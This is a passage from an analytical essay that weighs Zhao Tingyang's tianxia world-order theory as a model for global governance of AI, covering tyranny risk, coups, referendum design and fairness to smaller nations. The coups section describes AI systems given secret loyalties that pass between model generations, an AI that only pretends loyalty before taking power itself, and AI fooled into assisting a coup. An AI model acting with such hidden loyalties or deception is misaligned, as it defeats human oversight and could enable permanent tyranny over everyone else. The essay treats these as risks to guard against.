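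Denying chips to countries outside a treaty carries a risk, because a country that expects nothing from the order has little to lose by hiding a training run. Zhao made a similar argument about American dominance, writing that the best strategy for "frustrated and desperate countries" is to break the world order by any means available.

But even if the benefits were shared, a leader who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent would hold back only if restraint were worth more than 9.5, almost as much as winning. Building common interests may also take longer than the AI race lasts. And sharing the benefits would not stop a group that had stolen a model to cause a disaster.

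### Common norms without a ruler

States could instead enforce a common code on one another. For AI, countries that accepted inspections could agree to sell chips and share models only among themselves. Once enough countries belonged, the others would lose more by staying out than by joining. Members would also punish any country that protected an offender, so the offender's allies might abandon it rather than lose their own supply of chips.

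A universal code of this kind can itself be a singleton under Bostrom's definition if it covers enough. A full tianxia constitution that covered technology, money, climate and the political systems of states probably would be one, even without a president or an army, while a single rule against dangerous training runs probably would not. Zhao could therefore use such a code to avoid a ruler, but he would have to keep it narrow to avoid a singleton.

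Having no ruler would still be an advantage, because nobody could seize control of the world by capturing one office. But the code's followers would have to keep checking on one another, so surveillance would remain.

The code might also stop spreading before every country adopted it. If the United States and its partners followed one code, China and its partners followed another, and each group could make its own chips, neither would have much reason to switch. A state that broke one group's rules could turn to the other for protection. If one code became universal, it might be very hard to abandon even after it had proved harmful. The first country to leave would lose its access to chips, and there would be no king whom the others could overthrow to end the code.

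## Would tianxia's principles restrain those who hold the power?

A world authority that could stop every reckless AI project might also be impossible to remove. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warned that this could be the greater danger. Bostrom and Ćirković edited the book on global catastrophes that included this chapter, so Bostrom knew the objection about ten years before he described the freedom tag.

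### Why tyrannies have ended

Caplan writes about governments that tried to remake people as well as rule them, such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao. None lasted very long in that form. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

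Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and its future leaders then see how other people live and may stop believing in the regime. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shield its future leaders from such doubts for as long as it liked. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps a regime solve the problem of succession.

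Caplan's best evidence for luck is Mikhail Gorbachev. In a later Econlib post (2009), he argued that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have preserved Soviet communism forever, and that it fell because Gorbachev tried to reform it and handled the reforms badly. North Korea partly supports his argument. Its ruling family has twice passed power from father to son, even though the much freer South Korea is just across the border. But the family did so by cutting its people off from the South, and North Korea is now far poorer, whereas a world government could isolate its people without falling behind another country.

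On Econlib in 2008, Caplan recalled guessing that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. Bostrom's case for global governance mostly leaves out this risk. Caplan's figure includes futures in which no world government forms. If the chance of a world government is one half, the risk of lasting tyranny once one exists would be 10 per cent. Ilya Somin, a law professor who builds on Caplan's work, writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that the risk in the first century or two of a world government is far less than 50 per cent, but he thinks even a small risk should give people pause.

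Caplan found it particularly scary that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for a world government. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. That lesson is harder to apply to an arms race, because doing nothing lets the race continue. But he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of such a government, and that of all the dangers in the book only nuclear war gave him pause. He dismissed the danger from AI, which may turn out to solve a tyrant's problem of succession.

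### Rulers who don't need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay for both, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

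Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and expose it. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that all of them go along with it is less than 1 per cent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 95 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real conspirators influence one another.

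Some of the machines might openly obey one person. During a war scare, for example, a head of state could insist that military robots follow his orders, and engineers in a hurry might not decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal. Other machines might have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation could build the same loyalty into the next, including the models an army eventually buys. A few leaders might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack, persuade and plan. All this requires AI far beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Both kinds of loyalty are most dangerous once governments and armies rely on the machines.

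A ruler with such machines might never have to give up power, because an AI system could pursue his goals indefinitely, while human heirs can lose faith in them. Davidson and colleagues think other countries could still prevent this kind of lock-in if the coup leaders controlled only one country. Leaders who dominated the whole world could make it permanent. A world authority with loyal AI would therefore combine both dangers Caplan identified. A cautious ruler might hesitate because an AI that only pretended to be loyal could let him win and then take power itself, but that risk wouldn't protect anyone else.

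### Could people still overthrow the centre?

Zhao says briefly that a world government that acts unjustly or misuses its powers forfeits its right to rule, and that the people may then rebel. He names no court or official to decide when this has happened, so the people must judge for themselves, and they might not notice. Caplan thinks totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used the rest to try to change human nature. A ruler who only wanted to stay in office could be much gentler, and might never do anything shocking enough to start a revolution.

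One Zhou king tried to keep power through surveillance. According to the *Discourses of the States*, an ancient collection that Zhao also cites, King Li oppressed his subjects in the ninth century BC, and they complained about him. He employed a shaman from the state of Wei to watch for critics, and killed the people the shaman reported. Soon nobody dared to speak, and people who met on the road only exchanged glances. The king was delighted. The Duke of Shao warned him that stopping people's mouths was more dangerous than damming a river. Three years later, his subjects drove him into exile.

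This is how the mandate of heaven should work, since the people removed a bad king and the dynasty continued. But King Li had to rely on informers, who couldn't be everywhere, and on human guards, who might refuse to die for him. Freedom tags could have detected the plot while people were still whispering about it, and robot guards would not have changed sides. AI could also make it harder to know whether a ruler had lost the people's support. Zhao would judge this by whom they freely choose to follow, but a ruler who controlled the news and watched every conversation could produce crowds that appeared to follow him freely.

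In 2024 an interviewer for *Vestnik RUDN* asked Zhao about the fear that tianxia would replace an American-centred system with a Chinese-centred one. Zhao called the fear groundless. He argued that domination is no longer the best way for a state to survive and may even destroy it, and he cited Mao's remark that where there is oppression there is resistance. But resistance restrains a ruler only if it can hurt him. Davidson and colleagues point out that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing once AI can do the strikers' jobs.

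The ruler would become safe from revolution only gradually. Robots need chips, electricity and repairs, and as long as people supply any of these, they can refuse to. For a while, a few dozen engineers at a chip factory might have more power over the ruler than a million protesters. They would lose that power once machines could do their work. The threat of revolution could therefore be serious when a tianxia order began but empty a generation later, even if its constitution had not changed.

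The limit on the centre's army would weaken in much the same way. A Zhou state's strength depended largely on its land and people, which changed slowly and were visible to its neighbours. A centre with robot factories could add divisions in months, and a software update might improve all of them overnight. Even if everyone respected the ratio, it could be misleading. If the centre had six divisions and its possible opponents had seven, but all thirteen used software that was secretly loyal to the head of the centre, he would control all thirteen.

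A plotter also doesn't need to outnumber everyone. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, if they could keep other forces from intervening. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A tianxia order could easily adopt both rules. They have the same purpose as the Zhou limit, but cover who controls the machines as well as the number of divisions.

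### Nowhere to go

Free movement has a great advantage over revolution, because one person can leave without having to prove that the ruler is unjust or persuade others to join in. When people left a Zhou state, its ruler lost farmers, taxpayers and soldiers, so he had good reason to treat them well. A ruler whose machines did all the work might welcome his critics' departure, and could still watch them after they left.

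The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. Zhao can partly answer this because he would keep separate states, so somebody who disliked one state's schools could move to another. But nobody could move away from a rule made under world sovereignty. Zhao's theory would put the control of dangerous technology at that level, and the AI-risk proposals make those powers strongest.

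In the 2024 interview Zhao compared the world under "no outside" to Noah's ark, with every country on board. The principle would protect many people. MIRI's draft treaty denies chips to countries that do not join and allows members to attack them, whereas a tianxia order would have to count their interests like everyone else's. A person expelled by their own state would still belong to the larger order. But people who objected to those in power would have no way to leave.

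Exile has often been useful to people who wanted to change their government. Sun Yat-sen spent most of the sixteen years before China's 1911 revolution abroad, where he raised money and support against the Qing dynasty. In 1896 Qing officials seized him in London and held him in their legation, and the British government made them release him. The Qing emperor claimed to rule all under heaven, but Britain did not accept that claim. In a complete tianxia order, no other government would have been independent enough to help Sun.

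*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to external forces, internal resistance or value drift (a gradual change in what a regime believes). Tianxia's "no outside" principle rules out external forces by definition. Its cultural independence might encourage value drift, because states that lived differently could show the centre's future leaders that there were alternatives. Foreign countries have this effect in Caplan's argument, but under tianxia these states would be inside the system.

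Zhao tells a good story in favour of such differences. Around 530 BC a duke said he most appreciated people who shared his opinions, because this made for harmony. His minister Yanzi replied that this was only sameness. He compared harmony to a well-made soup, and said nobody could bear to eat a soup made by adding water to water. He thought the same was true of a lord and his ministers.

This protection is weak because the centre would decide how far it extended. The Zhou centre judged whether each sub-state was legitimate, so a ruler could withdraw recognition from a state whose example he disliked. He could also shut down people's newspapers, leave them their cooking and wedding customs, and say that he had respected their culture.

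Refusing to define enemies would take away one of a tyrant's favourite excuses. Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on Caplan's 2005 post, argued that a despot who wants extraordinary powers needs an external enemy, which a world government wouldn't have. That's a fair point, but Stalin found many of his victims at home and called them enemies of the people. A world authority over AI could make an even stronger accusation, that someone was planning to destroy the world. A few such people may exist, and the charge would be easy to make and very hard to disprove, especially if the evidence was secret. Since the centre would be responsible for enforcing the ban on enemies against itself, an accused person would need someone else to hear the case.

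### What formal safeguards would add

Davidson and colleagues would rather avoid a single central AI project unless other risks make it necessary. If one is necessary, they want to make it as hard as possible for its leaders to seize power. The table compares some common safeguards with what tianxia already contains.

| Safeguard | What it would mean for a world AI authority | Does tianxia already imply it? |
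|---|---|---|
| Divided control | Several bodies must agree before the authority uses its strongest powers | Yes. Zhao gives vetoes to expert committees and the Zhou centre never had all the troops |
| Outside audit | Independent experts test the authority's AI for hidden loyalties | Partly. The centre examines the states, but nobody examines the centre |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers end unless the members renew them | Partly. A ruler can lose the mandate, but it has no fixed term |
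| Courts | Judges can overrule the authority and free an accused person | No. The centre settles disputes between states, and no judge stands over it |
| Protected whistleblowers | Staff can report abuses without losing their jobs or their freedom | Partly. Ministers out of favour could move, but not beyond the king's reach |

Zhao's proposal for "smart democracy" already divides control. In Zarrow's summary, two committees, one from the natural sciences and one from the humanities, could veto voters' choices. Extra vetoes make abuse less likely but increase the risk of paralysis. If three bodies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are is 0.1 per cent. But if each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking an urgent decision, the chance that at least one does so is about 27 per cent. The protection against abuse would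 also largely disappear if all three relied on AI advisers from one company with a secret agenda.

Zhao's principles support outside audits more strongly than he seems to notice. He holds that a political institution is good only if it works at every level, and he criticizes the United States for playing one political game at home and another abroad. By that standard, a centre that inspects its members should let them inspect it. He also thinks the world would fall into disorder if any player made the rules for a game it was playing. He meant America, but the objection applies equally to a world authority that built its own AI and judged its own conduct.

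Finding competent auditors would be harder. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one project is far ahead, outsiders may lack the skill to check its work. A rival laboratory would have that skill, but a laboratory such as MAGIC is meant to have no rivals. The best compromise is probably to follow their advice and share the strongest models with several independent groups, who could use them to examine the centre's systems, although this would also give more people the chance to steal a model.

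Expiry dates would be easy to add to tianxia. Zhao already makes a ruler's legitimacy conditional, so a ruler's powers could expire while the world order continued. This would make a difference when opinion is divided. If a council of ten split evenly over an emergency power, the power would end if a majority had to renew it, rather than continuing until a majority cancelled it. MIRI's draft treaty makes emergency changes to its limits lapse unless the Council approves them.

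Courts fit tianxia less easily than the other additions, because Zhao follows Mozi in thinking that political order comes down from the highest level, and a court that could overrule that level would seem to rank above it. Zhao could still keep the idea of a top level by putting a court there beside the executive. Many national governments obey judges who have no soldiers, and these countries are still regarded as having one government. He would then have to answer Debray's question about who appoints the judges.

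Whistleblowers need somewhere safe to go, and a tianxia order could provide this only if its states could refuse to hand them over to the centre. It would also need people in a position to blow the whistle. If AI did all the sensitive work, no engineer would see anything worth reporting. The authority might therefore have to employ human staff it didn't need for the work itself, so that someone could object.

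Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could try to remove any of these safeguards. They reply that one person cannot remove all of them alone, and that leaders may not consider seizing power until they see a clear opportunity. Their advice on safeguards is mainly for democracies, which already have legislatures, courts and a free press. A new world authority would have to build equivalents from nothing, ideally before it got the AI.

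### Would better officials be enough?

Zhao's best reply is that all these checks depend on people who want to use them. An auditor can ignore violations, and a frightened judge can approve anything. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts his orders first, and the courts allow it under pressure. A relational ethic is meant to shape what officials themselves want. Someone who had absorbed Yanzi's lesson would want colleagues who disagreed, and someone who put reducing hostility first would take little pleasure in crushing opponents.

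An ethic can restrain powerful people for a long time, but a single popular leader can break it. George Washington gave up the American presidency after two terms although no law required it, and his example held for more than 140 years, until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940. Americans later wrote the limit into their constitution.

People can often recover from a bad ruler in an ordinary state, but they might not recover from a bad head of a world authority. If he could lock in his rule, the good character of the other heads would not help. Even if each head had a 98 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that thirty in a row would be trustworthy is only about 55 per cent.

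People might try to teach the ethic to AI systems instead. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train these systems to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, which would restore something like the check provided by soldiers who won't fire on a crowd. They also warn that AI systems usually have less information about the situation than people do and are easier to fool. A general could tell them that the crowd was staging the coup. Zhao would also worry, because he thinks AI becomes most dangerous when it can reflect on its own rules. He could accept a system that refused a fixed list of orders, but probably not one that decided for itself whether the ruler still had the mandate of heaven.

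Zhao argues that a tianxia system must wait because loud moral declarations cannot replace material conditions, and the same should be true of keeping its rulers honest. Cheap energy and capable machines might help, because officials have less reason to rob people when there is plenty for everyone. But power would remain just as scarce, since two people can't both have the final say.

Zhao credits the Zhou leaders with brilliance, but in his account their unusual situation also gave them a strong material reason to be considerate, since they were too few to rule by force. A centre with an army of loyal machines could rule by force. Its officials might recite the same principles, but they would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

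A tianxia order that took this seriously would deliberately keep its centre dependent on its members. One group of states might make the centre's chips, another might supply its electricity, and human staff from all of them might have to approve its most serious decisions. Each group could then stop a tyrant, but it could also obstruct a good government or protect an offender. The arrangement would be slow and expensive, and the members would have to keep funding it long after machines could do the work without them.

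## Would people have better reason to accept a tianxia order?

A centre that depends on its members will last only while they think it worth supporting. Whether people accept an authority is a separate question from whether it has the right to rule. A court may have every right to free an unpopular defendant even if the decision angers the public, and people may still adore a dictator who stole an election.

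A world authority over AI would need both the right to rule and people's acceptance. Without that right, it would be deceiving the people who accepted it. Even with the right, it would have to watch and threaten far more people if they rejected it, which would be unlikely to win them over.

### Rescue and consent

Writers on AI risk usually justify a powerful authority by the size of the disaster it would prevent. Bostrom argues this way, so his argument hardly depends on the authority being legitimate.

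This is a good argument for somebody to stop a reckless training run, but it doesn't show that the United States and China should be the ones to do so, or that they should keep the power for decades. Similarly, a passer-by may pull a drowning stranger out of a river without asking, but that doesn't settle which of several people on the bank should jump in, or entitle the rescuer to decide when the stranger may swim in future. The argument also persuades only people who agree that the danger exists.

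A treaty adds consent, at least from the states that sign it. Under international law, however, a treaty ordinarily does not bind a state that has not agreed to it. MIRI's draft would let members attack a data centre in a country that never joined, and that attack would again have to be justified by the size of the disaster. A government's consent also may not reflect what its people think. A dictator can sign without asking anybody, and a people without a state, such as the Kurds, has no government to sign for it.

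### Hearts and minds

Zhao's alternative is an order that all peoples accept in their hearts. In his 2021 essay *A Feasible Smart Democracy*, he explains why he thinks winning an argument is not enough. Reasons can persuade the mind, but interests, emotions and values belong to the heart, and someone can lose a debate without actually conceding anything. For example, scientists might convince a government that a new AI system is dangerous, but the government might still refuse a pause because its people would find foreign inspectors humiliating.

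Zhao writes that two things have historically united the hearts of a community. One is shared beliefs, including religion and a common history. The other is shared interests, so that each person's security is also everyone's. Either works passably well. He thinks modern societies are too fragmented to share many beliefs, but that common threats unite people more easily than common ambitions do. If he is right, the threat from a catastrophic technology should be one of the better foundations for a world order, provided people agree that the threat exists.

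In a September 2026 poll in six rich Western countries, between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents in each country thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax. The polling firm Public First questioned more than 2,000 adults in each country (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) from 13 to 15 September for the news organization Politico.

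Public First also asked people whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue for the sake of significant benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, while between 30 and 40 per cent preferred to continue. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so even the British figure does not establish a majority. More encouragingly for supporters of a treaty, most respondents in several countries said they could accept falling behind other countries if this meant a safer approach. But nearly half of those who voted for Trump in 2024 thought the United States should keep up even if it had to take risks.

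People who want a pause may not want a world authority to enforce it. The closest evidence on international control is the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), a survey of American adults. Asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with the companies that develop AI in fourth place. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but the result is interesting because Zhao also wants scientists to have a large say. However, an international scientific organization might only publish advice, and the question did not cover whether Americans would let foreign inspectors into a data centre in Virginia or obey an order to close it.

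None of these figures measures what is in the hearts of all peoples. The six countries in the Politico poll have about 8 per cent of the world's population, and none is in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67 per cent of 1,509 American adults in favour of a temporary pause, 16 per cent against and 17 per cent unsure. That is well above the support in Politico's poll. Verasight asked about systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" and told respondents that some experts had proposed the pause and that it would last until stronger regulations were in place, but did not mention any benefits that people might lose by waiting. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found 64 per cent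 support for an immediate pause until developers have proved the technology safe.

This would not surprise Zhao, who distinguishes public opinion from what people want at heart. He says that ballots and surveys may not show this deeper will, because fashion, false news, money and power can distort opinion. He calls the result "publicracy", a system in which those who manufacture public opinion rule through the forms of democracy. The worry is particularly reasonable for AI, since Google, Meta and xAI would lose money from a pause and have large platforms where people get their news.

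A ruler could abuse his distinction, however. A world authority that lost a vote could say that the media had misled the voters and that their hearts were still with it. To prevent this, Zhao needs a procedure whose result binds the authority even when the authority thinks the voters are wrong.

### Smart democracy

Zhao proposes a procedure called "smart democracy", in which the public decides what is desirable and experts decide what is feasible. Every voter has one vote for an option and one against. The option with the highest net approval wins, and ties go to the option with more positive votes. In his example, an option with 51 per cent for and 31 per cent against (a net approval of 20) loses to one with 41 per cent for and 11 per cent against (a net approval of 30).

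Zhao wants the negative vote to protect minorities. He imagines a candidate, A, who would give everyone the same benefit, and a rival, B, who would give 51 per cent of voters a little more and the other 49 per cent a little less. If each voter has only a positive vote, B wins by 51 to 49. If each also has a negative vote, A can win as long as B's supporters don't use theirs. A's net approval is then 49, while B's is 51 − 49 = 2 because A's supporters vote against B. But if B's supporters vote against A to help B, A's net approval falls to 49 − 51 = −2 and B wins. Zhao assumes that most voters are selfish, so he should expect B's supporters to do this.

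The experts then vote. Zhao takes this stage from the *Book of Documents*, a Chinese classic in which the sage Jizi advises the Zhou king on difficult decisions. Jizi counted five opinions: the king's, the ministers', the people's and two divinations. If both divinations were unfavourable, the plan was not feasible, even if the king, ministers and people all supported it. Zhao argues that divination had the standing then that science has now, and replaces the two divinations with two committees of leading scholars. Their members could not hold important government posts and would have to publish their finances, and any unexplained increase in wealth would disqualify them.

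Zhao's accounts of the committees differ. The 2016 book that Zarrow reviewed and the 2021 essay both describe two, one for the sciences and one for the humanities, though Zhao admits in the essay that one might do just as well and that he kept two out of respect for Jizi. In both interviews published in 2024, with Hanafi and with *Vestnik RUDN*, he mentions only a scientific committee and doesn't explain why he leaves out the humanities one.

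The difference would matter for AI because scientists can judge whether inspectors would notice a hidden training run, but they have no special knowledge of whether it is fair to make people in a poor country wait ten years for medicines that AI might have discovered. A committee of philosophers and historians might not know either, but it would at least consider the question part of its job.

### A vote on pausing frontier AI

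If the whole world voted yes or no on a pause, Zhao's second vote would make little difference, because a vote for one side already counts against the other. It could matter a great deal if there were three options.

| Option | For | Against | Net approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of more powerful models | 45 | 35 | +10 |
| Continue under binding safety standards | 35 | 10 | +25 |
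| Continue without new rules | 20 | 55 | −35 |

The pause wins if each person has one vote, but the safety standards win under Zhao's rule because hardly anyone objects to them. Zhao intends this result, since he wants negative votes to push people towards moderate options. Moderation is usually a virtue in politics, but here it could lead people to choose standards too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

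Whoever wrote the ballot would have a lot of influence. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory standards beat a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, but the same ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17. A politician who wanted the ban would only have to leave mandatory standards off the ballot. Zhao's rules for the two rounds of voting do not cover who writes the ballot.

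Suppose the public chose a pause anyway. Under the rules in the 2021 essay, a proposal is deferred until conditions are right if one committee refuses to support it. If both reject it, the public has to think of something else. Developers would go on training during a deferral, so a single committee could defeat the pause by saying that the world wasn't ready to enforce it. That judgement might also be self-fulfilling, because governments would be less willing to sign up to a pause that the experts had called unworkable.

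Zhao could solve much of this by reversing the question, so that people vote on whether developers *may* train more powerful models. A doubtful committee would then delay the training instead of the pause. A public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute takes this approach. Its signatories, who include five Nobel laureates, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Zhao's scheme could easily accommodate that rule, because its two rounds also require the agreement of the public and the experts.

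Giving the committees the final say creates another problem that follows from Zhao's own defence of democracy. He argues that democracies rarely have violent revolutions because voters share the blame for what they chose, while a government with full power bears full responsibility when things go wrong. His committees would have what he calls the ultimate power to determine public choices, so they would bear much of the blame too. If they rejected a pause that most of humanity had voted for and a disaster followed, the survivors would have strong reason to revolt.

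A worldwide vote would also leave small nations exposed to the will of the majority. Zhao speaks of the hearts of all *peoples*, but his rule counts individual voters, and more than a third of the world's people live in India and China. The committees would not protect small nations, because they judge whether a plan can work, not whether it is fair. Small nations would have to rely on Confucian improvement, Zhao's rule that a change must benefit everyone.

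### Who would have to be compensated?

A hypothetical pause in AI development affects three countries. Country A leads in AI, B is a close rival, and C has no frontier AI of its own. Each gains 4 units from the lower risk of catastrophe, but they lose different amounts by waiting.

| Country | Gain in safety | Loss from pausing | Net result | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −6 | −2 | Receives 3 | +1 |
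| B | +4 | −2 | +2 | Pays 1 | +1 |
| C | +4 | −1 | +3 | Pays 2 | +1 |

The pause produces a net gain of 3 units, but without compensation it fails Zhao's test because A loses. It can pass only if A receives more than 2 units from the others. With the payments in the table, it passes. These payments need not be in cash. For example, B and C might offer A better terms of trade.

If B refused to contribute, C could save the agreement by paying A 2.5, which would leave A and C with 0.5 each while B kept its full 2. If C refused, the agreement would fail, because B would have to pay A more than B gained. C could therefore offer only 0.2 and insist that B pay 1.9.

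A's refusal would be the hardest to overcome. If A's leaders thought the danger was exaggerated, they might value the extra safety at 1 instead of 4. They would then expect to lose 5 and demand more than 5 in compensation. B and C could not pay that without losing everything they gained. B and C could try to pause without A, but if that made them only 1 unit safer, B would lose 1 and C would gain nothing. By A's estimate, then, nobody should pause. The world institution could use its experts' estimate instead, pay A its 3 units and announce that A had benefited, but A's people would probably not feel in their hearts that they had.

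The split in the table is also unjust, because C has done nothing to create the danger yet pays twice as much as B to make A stop. Once countries learned that they could earn money this way, some might start a reckless project just to be paid to end it. Zhao could avoid this by measuring gains against a world in which no country is allowed to endanger the others, so that A would have no claim to its 6 units. But he has not set a baseline, and A would certainly object to that one.

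In 2021 he softened the standard a little by describing it as an ideal that institutions can only approximate, and said that even partial success could produce something close to consensus. Approximating it might be enough for a pause. The institution would at least have to consider what C gains and loses, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States and China decide without C's vote. C would therefore have a better reason to accept the tianxia order, even if it disliked what it had to give up.

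### A Chinese order?

Fair payments would not satisfy people who thought that the institution belonged to someone else. Callahan (2008), in *Chinese visions of world order*, concluded that tianxia offers a new hegemony, an updated version of imperial China's hierarchical government, rather than a way beyond hegemony. The China Story reports that some of Zhao's Chinese critics have also warned of a revived hierarchy centred on China.

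The Chinese government has often promised never to seek hegemony, but the Chinese word, *ba*, is narrower than the English one. *Hegemony in Chinese* explains that *ba* implies leadership that is immoral. A state that thought itself virtuous could therefore lead the world and believe it had kept its promise. Hopwood-Phillips (2025) makes the same complaint about tianxia's supporters in *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, arguing that they promise China will never be immoral but don't promise it will never dominate, and that China would judge its own conduct.

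He is also scathing about the idea that peoples joined the old tianxia willingly. The Mongols and the Manchus both needed decades of war to establish the dynasties that Zhao cites as evidence of tianxia's openness. His best example is imperial Japan's twentieth-century proposal for a "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere" under its own leadership, which Hopwood-Phillips regards as much like a tianxia. China refused to be absorbed into it. The Japanese army's brutality is enough to explain the refusal, but the example does suggest that a family of nations looks less attractive to those who don't lead it.

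Zhao denies wanting China to lead a tianxia order. He told *Vestnik RUDN* that tianxia originally meant a world of and for all peoples, not one ruled by the strong. When Hanafi asked him how present-day China measured up to tianxia, he was unsure it could serve as a model. *The Economist* reported in 2011 that he advocated a voluntary system of equality, and *Asian Review of Books* found no special role for China in his 2019 book.

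Zarrow does not think Zhao was writing cover for Chinese expansion, but he has reservations about the book. He finds special pleading for Chinese wisdom in it, and at least an implied blindness to China's own record of imperialism. He also points out that every historical tianxia depended on a particular state that claimed it. His judgement seems the fairest, because people deciding whether to accept a world authority would have to consider who was likely to run it as well as what the philosopher who proposed it had meant.

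Xiang (2023), in *Tianxia and Its Decolonial Counterparts*, offers a more sympathetic reading, comparing Zhao's theory to the hopes of thinkers from formerly colonized countries for a world without racial hierarchy. She argues that being Chinese traditionally meant belonging to a civilization, not an ethnic group, so outsiders could join. That is more generous than a racial hierarchy, but if outsiders had to adopt the centre's civilization to join, the centre still decided what counted as civilized.

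Smart democracy has its own hierarchy, with the learned above everyone else. David Ownby, who translated the 2021 essay, notes that Zhao discusses France and the United States in it but not contemporary China. He suggests that a reader might see the Communist Party as the expert committees, though the Chinese people are certainly not voting to set the agenda. But Zhao would look for prize-winning experts, and scientists from the United States and Europe have won most of the Nobel prizes. A committee picked this way might look more like American dominance than Chinese.

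The word "tianxia" also fits American power fairly well. The historian Wang Gungwu wrote of an "American tianxia" in 2013, and the sociologist Salvatore Babones developed the idea in a 2017 book of that name. Babones argues that elites in other countries look to the United States for approval much as neighbouring rulers once looked to the Chinese emperor, and that ambitious people everywhere have good reasons to keep the system going. This is a difficulty for Zhao, who wrote in 2006 that the best sign of legitimacy is whom people freely choose to follow, because the United States might have had a respectable claim to the mandate of heaven by that test.

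The Shanghai historian Xu Jilin wants to keep tianxia as an ideal of civilization but remove its centre and the ranking of peoples around it. In *The New Tianxia*, the translation of a 2015 essay, Xu (2018) describes the traditional idea as both that ideal and a picture of the world with China's central plains in the middle. The translators at Reading the China Dream present the essay as an attempt to reclaim Chinese tradition for liberal ends, against writers who insist that China's civilization is unique. Hopwood-Phillips, who dislikes most tianxia theory, quotes Xu's 2012 remark that if the revival meant a culture opposed to mainstream world civilization, "we are better off without such an awakening". But *Whither Chinese IR*, a critical study of tianxia theories, argues that even Xu's version is still ethnocentric.

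An AI inspectorate in the spirit of Xu's proposal might draw its staff from many countries, rotate its leadership and give no permanent seat to the United States or China. Vietnamese or Mexican voters would then have less reason to see it as the instrument of a powerful neighbour and more reason to let its inspectors in. But it would still need someone to act when a government locked the inspectors out, and the United States and China would be best able to do that.
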